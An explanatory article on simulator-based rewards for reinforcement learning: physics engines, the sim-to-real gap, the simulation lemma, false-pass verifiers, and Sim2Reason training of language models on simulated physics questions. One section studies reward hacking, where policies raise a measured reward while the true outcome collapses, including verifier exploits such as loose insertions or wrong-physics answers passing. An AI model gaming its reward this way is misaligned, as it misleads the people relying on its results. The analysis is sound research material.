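# Simulation and physical experiments as rewards for reinforcement learning, and the gap between simulation and reality

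## Verifiers, simulators and the gap between simulation and reality

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This requires no demonstrations of the task, but it often requires millions of scores. For a robot, a drone or a chemical experiment, people are too slow to provide that many and real trials cost too much, so engineers often take the score from a simulator, a program that computes how a physical system responds to actions. The trained program then has to work outside the simulator, where friction, motors and cameras behave a little differently.

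### Learning to balance a pole

The standard beginner's exercise in reinforcement learning is the cart pole. A program pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Gymnasium, a library of practice environments, specifies the rules in *Cart Pole*. At each step, the program receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then chooses one of the two pushes and receives a reward of +1. The attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

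The policy is the rule that turns the four numbers into a push, and it is usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt, and its return is the total reward it collects. A policy that pushes at random drops the pole after a couple of dozen steps, while a perfect policy gets a return of 500.

Training starts from something close to the random policy. The algorithm runs a batch of rollouts, compares their returns, changes the network's weights to make the pushes in the better rollouts more probable, and repeats. Many such algorithms use only rollouts and returns, not the laws of motion, so the same method works for poles, drones and chemistry. It also reinforces anything that raises the return, whether or not the designer intended it.

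Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a 500-step rollout has a return of about 99 and a 20-step rollout about 18.

The cart pole is unusually easy in one respect, because the four numbers are the complete state of the system. A real robot must estimate its state from camera images and joint readings.

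### Why physical tasks are hard to score

A verifier takes an attempt and returns a score. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a function from a context (observations, a goal, perhaps an instruction in words) and a candidate behaviour to a score. For the cart pole, a couple of comparisons on exact numbers are enough.

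Mathematics and code come close to that ideal. A program can compare a final answer with the known one or check a proof line by line, and software usually comes with tests that run in seconds. This is why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models with automatic checks instead of human ratings, developed in these fields.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction to a robot to open a drawer usually doesn't specify how far, so somebody has to write the criterion. Something then has to judge from imperfect sensors whether the drawer meets it. One success proves little, because contact and sensor noise vary from trial to trial, and a person or machine has to close the drawer before each repetition. Wan and colleagues add that judging the result only at the end may be too late, since a single wrong movement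 can break the hardware, and that a pass or fail hides differences in progress, safety and quality.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, Embodied First Exam, measures the effect of two of these handicaps on coding agents that control simulated robots. A physical robot doesn't know the exact state of every object, and it can't return the scene to a saved state at will. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 28% of the default tests when it had only the robot's sensors and could not reset the scene. Its pass rate rose to 45% with exact knowledge of every object's state, 53% with unlimited resets to saved states, and 68% with both.

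A physical verdict can come from four places:

- **A physics engine**, a simulator built on the laws of mechanics, computes what would have happened. It holds the exact position of every object, so a one-line test of the final state can serve as the reward.
- **A learned model** replaces equations with a neural network trained on recordings. It may predict what happens next, in which case it is a world model, or it may watch an attempt and judge it. It can cover tasks for which nobody can write equations, but it becomes unreliable away from its training data.
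- **A real trial** gets the physics right by definition. It costs robot time, and a sensor, a person or a trained success detector must still read the outcome, with errors of its own.
- **A laboratory measurement** takes the score from an instrument, for example the yield of a reaction. The answer may take hours or days, and the instrument measures one quantity, which may not be quite the one the chemist cares about.

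Wan and colleagues compare verifiers on availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early in a rollout it arrives and how often it can be requested. Credibility is how well a high score indicates success at the task. Across human judges, written rules, trained networks and the policy's own internal signals, they find that credibility falls as availability rises. This pattern comes from the literature and has not been measured directly, as robotics still has no shared benchmark of how easily a policy can exploit each verifier. Physics engines don't fit the pattern well, because an exact check takes almost no extra compute once the engine is running, and its credibility depends on how closely the engine matches the world.

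How a score is used matters as much as where it comes from. A verifier that is right on average is good enough for someone who only ranks finished policies. A training reward has to meet a stricter standard, which Wan and colleagues describe as having no exploitable region. Training searches for high scores, so if the verifier scores even one rare kind of failure as a success (a false pass), that failure can become the policy's main behavior.

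### How a physics engine works

A physics engine stores the state, meaning the position and velocity of every joint and object. From the state and the forces it computes accelerations, moves everything forward by a short time step, and repeats. For the cart pole, Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole* gives the whole update in four lines:

$$x \to x + v\,\Delta t \qquad v \to v + a\,\Delta t \qquad \theta \to \theta + \omega\,\Delta t \qquad \omega \to \omega + \alpha\,\Delta t$$

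Here *x* and *v* are the cart's position and velocity, *θ* and *ω* the pole's angle and angular velocity, *a* and *α* the two accelerations, and Δ*t* the time step. This method, Euler integration, treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step, although both change, so it produces an error even when the laws of motion are exactly right. For example, a dropped ball falls 4.91 metres in one second, but Euler integration with 20-millisecond steps gives 4.81 metres because each step uses the speed at its start. The shortfall is ½*gt*Δ*t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time of the fall, so 2-millisecond steps reduce it from ten centimetres to one but require ten times as much computation.

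Real engines use better integration schemes, but the choice of scheme still affects the results. *Computation*, a chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robotics research, describes a complicated pendulum that should conserve energy. Its motion quickly diverges under one integrator, loses energy under another, and behaves well under a third. The manual calls the time step perhaps the most important setting, because a step that is too large makes the simulation unstable and one that is too small wastes computing time.

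For a robot with many joints, the accelerations come from one matrix equation:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

*M* is the inertia, *c* combines gravity and the forces due to rotation, and *τ* contains the motor torques and other applied forces. The hard part is *f*, the force from contacts and other constraints, which *J* converts into joint coordinates.

Two stiff objects in contact push on each other through deformations far too small for the engine to represent, so the engine approximates the contact. A collision detector finds shapes that touch or overlap and reduces each contact to points, each with a direction and a depth. A solver then computes forces that separate the bodies and resist sliding, under Coulomb's rule that friction cannot exceed a coefficient *μ* times the force pressing the surfaces together. The permitted forces form a cone, which many engines replace with a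 pyramid because flat sides simplify the mathematics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that this biases friction toward the pyramid's corners. With a four-sided pyramid inside the cone, the maximum friction midway between two corners is 29% too low.

Engines also differ in how they remove an overlap. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft and separates the bodies over several steps, while PhysX, Nvidia's engine, treats contacts as hard and separates the bodies within one step. According to MuJoCo's manual, both approaches are approximations to physical reality, and each has its own weaknesses.

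Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) document one of those weaknesses in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. In a PhysX simulation with 4-millisecond steps, a robot policy placed a can correctly in a basket. Within a single step, the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The collision detector had reported a nonexistent overlap of about two centimetres because a fixed numerical threshold misclassified small pieces of the basket's thin wall. With a smaller threshold, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. This error penalised correct behaviour, but a policy in training can just as easily find an error that rewards bad behaviour.

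### Where simulation departs from reality

That can was the victim of a bug, and bugs have fixes. Most departures from reality are simplifications that engineers make knowingly, for speed or for want of measurements. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list them at length, with a typical symptom for each. Six of the most common are these:

| Source | Usual simulation | Real system | Symptom |
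|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Points, simplified friction, springs | Surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate | Objects slip out of a grasp |
| Flexible parts | Rigid links, ideal joints | Links bend and vibrate; joints have play | Unexpected behaviour with soft objects |
| Friction and mass values | Fixed estimates | Hard to measure, and they change over time | Movements overshoot or undershoot |
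| Battery | Constant supply | Voltage drops under load and with age | Motors deliver less torque than the motion needs |
| Delay | Motors respond at once | Motors, electronics and messages lag | Jerky or unstable motion at speed |
| Sensor noise | Simple random noise | Errors depend on distance, light and motion | A policy tuned to simple noise fails |

Better measurement helps with some rows of the table more than others. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed experiments on real objects with motion capture, measured properties such as the objects' mass, friction and stiffness, and rebuilt 14 of the experiments in three engines (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton). Even with the measured values, no engine reproduced all of the experiments faithfully. The largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft bodies. All other settings stayed at their defaults, so an expert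 could probably get better results by tuning an engine to one task.

However, a wrong model tuned to reproduce one measurement can still mispredict others. *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026) compared a real walking robot with MuJoCo's standard contact models. High friction made the simulated robot too fast because its feet could not slip backwards as they do in sand. Cutting the friction coefficient to 0.008, which is lower than that of ice, reduced the speed, but the feet still could not sink in. Such a model could match the robot's speed or its height, but not both.

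Even when a model is correct, its parameters can be ambiguous. Aljalbout and colleagues note that if a block on a table resists a push, the block may be heavy or the table may be rough, and it is impossible to tell which from the push alone.

### Two gaps

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two ideas that people often run together. The reality gap is a difference between environments. Let $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the probabilities of the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and $O(\cdot \mid s)$ the probabilities of what the sensors read in state *s*. The gap then has two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

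$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

*D* is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and 𝔼 denotes an average. The averages cover only situations from the real system, so neither formula counts the simulator's errors in situations that no real robot has been in. A policy may steer the simulator into such situations during training.

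The performance gap belongs to one policy *π*. Write $J(\pi)$ for its expected discounted return in an environment, with $R$ as the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. For example, a slow, cautious policy may do equally well in a crude simulator and in reality. Engineers can therefore either shrink the reality gap by system identification, which means measuring the real system to set the simulator's parameters, or make the policy robust to it, for instance through domain randomization, which varies those parameters during training.

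Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap between simulation and reality. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because it can favour a useless policy over a good one. Ignoring discounting, a cart-pole policy that balances for 500 steps in simulation and 450 on a real cart has a gap of 50, while a useless policy that always pushes right and drops the pole after ten steps in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, the objective also penalises a policy that does better in reality than in simulation.

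What an engineer wants is a high real return, and the gap matters because of what it says about that:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\geq\; J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)$$

A high simulated return and a small gap together guarantee a good real policy, but neither is enough alone. Training in simulation optimizes only the simulated return, $J_{\text{sim}}$. If the policy finds a simulator exploit, a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong, the simulated return can rise by 100 while the real return stays the same, so the gap grows by 100.

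## How a simulator's errors grow when a policy is optimised against it

Small errors at each step of a simulation can compound into a large error over a whole rollout, because each step starts from the state the last one produced. Training makes this worse, since it favours policies whose rewards the simulator overestimates. A few short calculations show how large both effects can get.

### The simulation lemma

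The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far one policy's simulated return can be from its real return. Suppose that both environments start in the same state and pay the same rewards, between 0 and *R* per step. Suppose also that for every state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which means that no event is more than ε likelier in one than in the other. Then

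$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof takes a few lines, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Let $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{real}}(s)$ be the policy's expected returns from state *s*. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state *s′*. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference, which leaves

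$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]$$

The first term averages the same values under two sets of probabilities. Values lie between 0 and *R*/(1−γ), so moving ε of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the average by at most ε*R*/(1−γ). The second term is at most γ times Δ, the largest difference between the two values at any state. Therefore Δ ≤ γε*R*/(1−γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

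The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because an error can occur at any of those steps and can eliminate the reward at every later step. With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, the highest possible return is 100. An error of ε = 0.001 then allows a difference of 9.9. An error of ε = 0.01 allows a difference of 99, which is almost the maximum return, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

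The classic proof is somewhat too pessimistic because it counts further errors in a rollout that has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr remove this double counting and get exact worst cases of 9.0 and 49.7. A cart pole illustrates the second case. If the simulated pole never falls, but the real one has a 1% chance at each step of falling for good, the simulated return is 100 and the real return is about 50.

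Total variation is a strict measure for physics because it ignores how far apart two differing outcomes are. If a deterministic simulator misplaces a ball by a micrometre, ε is 1 and the lemma is useless. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore often prefer measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which takes the size of the error into account.

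The lemma also needs ε to bound the simulator's error everywhere, including in states that no sensible policy visits. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version that replaces this maximum with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Unlike the reality gap, which averages over real situations, this average includes errors that a policy encounters only in simulation. However, it is specific to one policy and can rise as training changes that policy. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

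### Why real systems often do better

In the lemma's worst case, an error is permanent. Many physical systems recover from errors instead, either naturally or because a controller corrects them.

Suppose a simulator adds one millimetre of error to the position of a robot's hand at every step. If 90% of the existing error carries over to the next step, the total never exceeds ten millimetres. If the existing error instead grows by 10% per step, the total passes one metre within 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) calls the first case exponential incremental stability, meaning that the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially with time.

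Feedback can create this stability. A robot arm's policy often outputs only a target position, and a fast low-level controller measures where the arm is and drives it toward the target. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that such a controller makes the arm's response to position commands incrementally stable. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that when a policy learns by copying an expert, its errors can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

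In one well-understood class of problems, those with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a wrong model does much less harm than the lemma suggests. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied what happens when an engineer estimates the dynamics, designs the best controller for that estimate as if it were exact, and runs it on the real system. The extra cost, compared with the best possible controller, grows as the square of the error in the model's parameters, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains this with a Taylor series. The cost curve is flat at the optimum, so a small change in the controller barely changes the cost.

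This result holds only when the model's error is small. A larger error can produce a controller that fails to stabilise the real system, and the loss may then be infinite. Mania and colleagues note that a controller designed to tolerate model error works with less accurate models, but the upper bound on its loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

### Optimisation selects for errors

The simulation lemma concerns a single policy, but training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection makes the chosen policy's score too high even when the simulator is right on average.

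Suppose 1,000 policies would all earn a reward of 50 in reality, and the simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 5. The highest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the top policy scores about 66 in simulation. With ten policies the top score would be about 58, and with a million about 74. Searching more policies therefore raises the top simulated score, while the real reward of the selected policy stays at 50.

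In this example the choice does no harm, since all the policies are equally good, but the forecast is wrong by 16 points. If the policies' real values also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 around 50, the winner of 1,000 scores about 73, but its real value is about 61. It is better than the average policy, but half of its apparent advantage comes from error in its score.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) includes an experiment with the same structure. It computes a statistical upper limit on a policy's cost from simulated rollouts, and repeats this with fresh rollouts for 100 identical policies. The limits differ only because of chance differences in the rollouts, so the lowest one comes from a lucky set and may be lower than the policy's true cost. If each limit independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are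 right is 0.6%.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. They train on *n* simulators whose physical parameters, ξ, come at random from some distribution. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average return over these *n* simulators and $J(\pi,\xi)$ its return in one of them. The bias is

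$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big] \;\geq\; 0$$

The bias cannot be negative, because the policy that wins on the sampled simulators scores at least as high on them as the truly best policy, whose average score is unbiased. Sampling more simulators reduces it. In hardware tests with a ball-balancing plate and a cart pole, policies trained on a single model solved the task in simulation but failed on the real devices in every cart-pole trial and all but two plate trials. Policies trained with domain randomization mostly transferred.

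The proof assumes that the scores are unbiased and that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators. Without the second condition, extra simulators may not help. Testing the winner on fresh samples will expose an error caused by a lucky sample, but if every simulator has the same wrong contact model, the winner will score 66 however often an engineer repeats the test.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

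Even a systematic error has a limited cost if its size is limited. Suppose that no policy's simulated return is more than Δ from its real return. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best in the simulator. Then

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) \leq J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*) + \Delta \leq J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) + \Delta \leq J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) + 2\Delta$$

The policy with the highest simulated score is therefore worse in reality than the best policy by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the simulator's largest error on any policy. The gap reaches 2Δ when the simulator scores the best policy Δ too low and the chosen policy Δ too high. For example, if Δ is 10, a policy worth 80 in reality and a policy worth 60 can both score 70 in the simulator.

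Combining this with Lobel and Parr's worst cases gives a maximum loss of about 18 points out of 100 for ε = 0.001 and 99.5 for ε = 0.01. For tasks with a fixed number of steps *H*, *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) limits the loss to 2*H*²ε, so doubling the length of a task quadruples this limit. The argument assumes that training finds the simulator's best policy. If training finds a worse one, the shortfall adds to the limit.

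These limits are too loose to decide whether to deploy a policy. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) notes that the simulator's best policy may do worse in reality than the controller already in use. Dann and colleagues try to reduce the largest error directly by treating simulator training as a game. One player searches for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the other corrects the simulator to shrink that difference. Another approach, for learned simulators, is to penalise policies for entering regions where the model's predictions are uncertain.

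Tangri and Calliess instead test each new policy against real data before it runs. They use recorded rollouts of the current, safe controller, giving more weight to those whose actions the new policy would be more likely to choose. From these they compute an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, for instance from entering a hazardous area, and deploy the policy only if the limit is low enough. To allow for repeated selection, they divide one fixed risk of error among all future tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets half of this risk, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on.

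The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, but it requires independent rollouts, real dynamics that don't change, a candidate chosen without looking at the test data, and enough overlap between the two policies' actions. The method stayed within its safety limits on three benchmarks, although all three used a second simulator in place of the real world. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of real data.

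### Rare successes and false passes

Many physical tasks have a pass/fail verifier, and for these the share of passes that are real successes matters most. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts succeed, and the verifier passes every success but also 2% of failures. Of 10,000 attempts, the verifier passes all 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so only about a third of the 298 rewarded attempts are real successes.

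In general, if *p* is the success rate and *f* the share of failures that pass, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{real success} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for language models that solve mathematics problems. With the same verifier, 98% of the solutions that pass are correct when the policy's success rate is 50%, but only 0.5% are correct when it is one in 10,000. A pass is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks and at the start of training.

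Genuine finds may become scarcer as a search for new discoveries goes on. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such searches, shows that invalid results can then accumulate faster than new genuine ones if the false-pass rate stays fixed.

A batch of mostly false rewards can still train a good policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in which the verifier's errors are random. The direction of learning then depends on the share of successes that pass minus the share of failures that pass, which is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 in the example. As long as this difference is positive, training drives out wrong answers and noise mainly slows it down, because a success always receives a reward of 1 while a failure receives 0.02 on average. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, learning reversed as predicted when the difference fell below zero.

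The reassuring result depends on the errors being random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, specifies that the chance of an error must depend only on whether the answer is right. Physical verifiers often fail to meet this condition. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated test that counts an insertion as successful because the part has reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Suppose that such loose insertions make up 2% of failures and always pass. The overall false-pass rate is still 2%, but a loose insertion now earns as much reward as a good one and is twice as common at the start of training. Since the reward does not favour the good insertion, training may well settle on the loose one if it is easier.

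### What makes a reward hackable

Reward hacking is the general name for raising a measured reward at the expense of the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take one environment, a set of policies and two reward functions, with returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

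$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves one return and worsens the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the measured reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the measured reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms produces a conflict. But the pair becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, is worth 1.5 to the owner and scores 0.5, whereas cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1.

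Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies. But if the set is finite and its policies don't all behave alike, then for any reward there is another that forms an unhackable pair with it, ranks the policies differently, and doesn't give them all the same return. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

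The theorem also assumes a single environment, so it doesn't directly cover a simulator that gives the right reward but has the wrong physics. The definition can be extended by replacing the two returns with $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$, but the proof doesn't extend because it requires both returns to be weighted sums of the same visit counts, and a policy visits different states in simulation and in reality.

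Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since a single conflicting pair is enough even if training would never find it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) propose a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy and a measured reward that correlates with the true one on that policy's behaviour. The measured reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never a sensible target and tolerates a policy that is imperfect but still an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that rewards corrected by its method are not hackable in this sense.

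Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training reaches a bad policy because very different behaviours can receive the same score, combined with optimisation that pushes the policy into situations the evaluator rarely encountered. In some of the experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, the true return at first rose with the measured return, then suddenly collapsed while the measured return kept rising. Good real results early in training are therefore weak evidence about the final policy.

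## Language models graded by physics engines

Physics engines can also be used to train language models. A program can turn a simulated scene into a written question about what happens next, with the engine's result as the answer key, and a language model can learn from these questions as it would from mathematics problems. An engine can produce endless new questions, which could help fill a gap in training data. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) notes that less than 1% of the 800,000 question-and-answer pairs used to train DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, dealt with science and engineering.

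Before building the Sim2Reason system, its developers tried giving a language model a physics simulator as a tool, but the model often failed to write working simulation code.

### How Sim2Reason makes its questions

Objects combined at random rarely form a sensible physics problem, so Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote a small description language with three levels. A body is a single object, such as a block or a pulley, with adjustable numbers such as its mass. An entity is a set of bodies joined in a physically sensible way, such as a block hanging from a fixed pulley, with marked points where other entities can attach. A scene is a set of randomly chosen entities connected at those points. Each body has a piece of MuJoCo code and a template sentence, so the same random choices produce a simulation and an English description of it. The library includes inclined planes, collisions, springs,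 orbits, rockets that lose mass as they burn fuel, and charged particles in electric and magnetic fields.

MuJoCo then runs the scene and records velocities, forces, energies and string tensions. Some recordings go wrong partway through, for example when a block hits a pulley and the description doesn't mention the collision. To catch these, the program slides a window along each body's acceleration and cuts the recording where a value is more than five standard deviations from the window's mean.

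One recording can yield three kinds of question:

- **Numeric:** what is the velocity of block A after 3 seconds?
- **Reverse:** what is the mass of block A if its velocity after 3 seconds is 5 metres per second?
- **Symbolic:** what is the velocity of block A after time *t*, as a formula?

The main training runs use only numeric questions.

The next step removes questions that a model can answer correctly with the wrong physics. In one example, a block slides on a movable wedge, and a model that treats the two as a single body still gets the right number. Rewarding that answer would reinforce the mistake. The program simulates simplified versions of each scene, with one entity removed or one joint locked, and discards the question if any version gives the same answer as the full scene, which removes about 15% of the questions.

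During training, an answer earns a reward if it lies within 5% of the value that MuJoCo recorded. The margin allows for the simulator's numerical error, but it can also reward answers based on wrong physics. For example, if masses of 2 kg and 1 kg hang from a string over a disc-shaped pulley of 0.2 kg, they accelerate at 3.16 metres per second squared. A model that ignores the pulley's mass gets 3.27, which is 3.3% too high but within the margin. The filter would probably keep this question, because neither of its tests changes a pulley's mass.

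### The group-relative update

The training algorithm samples several answers to each question and compares them with one another. This is the idea of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most open reasoning models use in some form, and Sim2Reason uses a close variant. If answer *i* earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards of all the answers to that question have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of answer *i* is

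$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rare.

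The size of the change depends on ρ, the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model first produced it. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, for example, a correct answer stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. This prevents one batch of questions from changing the model too much.

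If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is common on hard questions. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly gets all eight attempts wrong about two-thirds of the time. Sim2Reason therefore keeps drawing questions until it has filled the batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

GRPO needs no second network to estimate how good an answer should be, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that its advantage estimates are biased, too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones. GRPO also gives full weight to flawed answers that pass the check, so the answer that ignores the pulley's mass would get the same advantage of +1.73 as a careful one.

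### Gains on exam questions

Most of the models trained for 200 updates on about 6,400 simulated questions in total, and the reinforcement learning used no human-written physics problems. Prabhudesai and colleagues then tested them on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad and 512 from an Indian textbook, with captions in place of diagrams. All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number before the B in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

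| Model | Simulated numeric questions | Olympiad | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% | 31.9% → 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% | 44.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 16.1% → 20.5% | 49.3% → 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% | 50.6% → 53.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 35.6% → 40.0% | 53.9% → 59.0% |

The abstract reports Olympiad gains of 5 to 10 points, but those in the table range from about 4.3 to 7.5. For the 32B model, the gain of 5.4 points is about four questions out of 77. The standard error of a single score on so few questions is about five points, although comparing the same questions before and after training is somewhat more precise. Gains this small have often proved unreliable in this field. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-examined results in mathematical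 reasoning and found that many recent conclusions did not hold up. Still, all five models improved on both tests, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

On tests other than JEEBench, the 32B model gained between 1.7 and 4.4 points. On mechanics questions from JEEBench, a set based on India's engineering entrance exam, its score rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the questions' close match with the simulated scenes. But the model gained only 3.3 points on the textbook questions, which also cover standard mechanics, so part of the JEEBench gain may have another cause, such as the model learning to present its answers in the required format.

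The paper calls these results zero-shot transfer from simulation to the real world, but the "real" tests are exam questions written by people, with no physical system involved. An Olympiad problem with ideal ropes and frictionless pulleys uses the same Newtonian mechanics as MuJoCo, and its official answer is often exact where the engine's is approximate. The errors in friction, delay and sensing that affect robots therefore don't arise. The model only has to transfer its skill at setting up and solving equations from template descriptions to freely written ones.

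The paper's before-and-after examples fit this reading. In one, a satellite in a circular orbit fires its engine and gains speed toward the Earth. Before training, the model subtracted this added speed from the orbital speed. Afterwards, it correctly combined the two as perpendicular vectors. Several other examples show fewer slips in arithmetic or calculus. On a problem about a rocket escaping from both a planet and a star, the 32B model succeeded in four of eight attempts after training, up from none, although that scene can't be built from the existing library of entities.

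### Whether other training would have done as well

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) raises the possibility that the simulator mattered little. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Spurious rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

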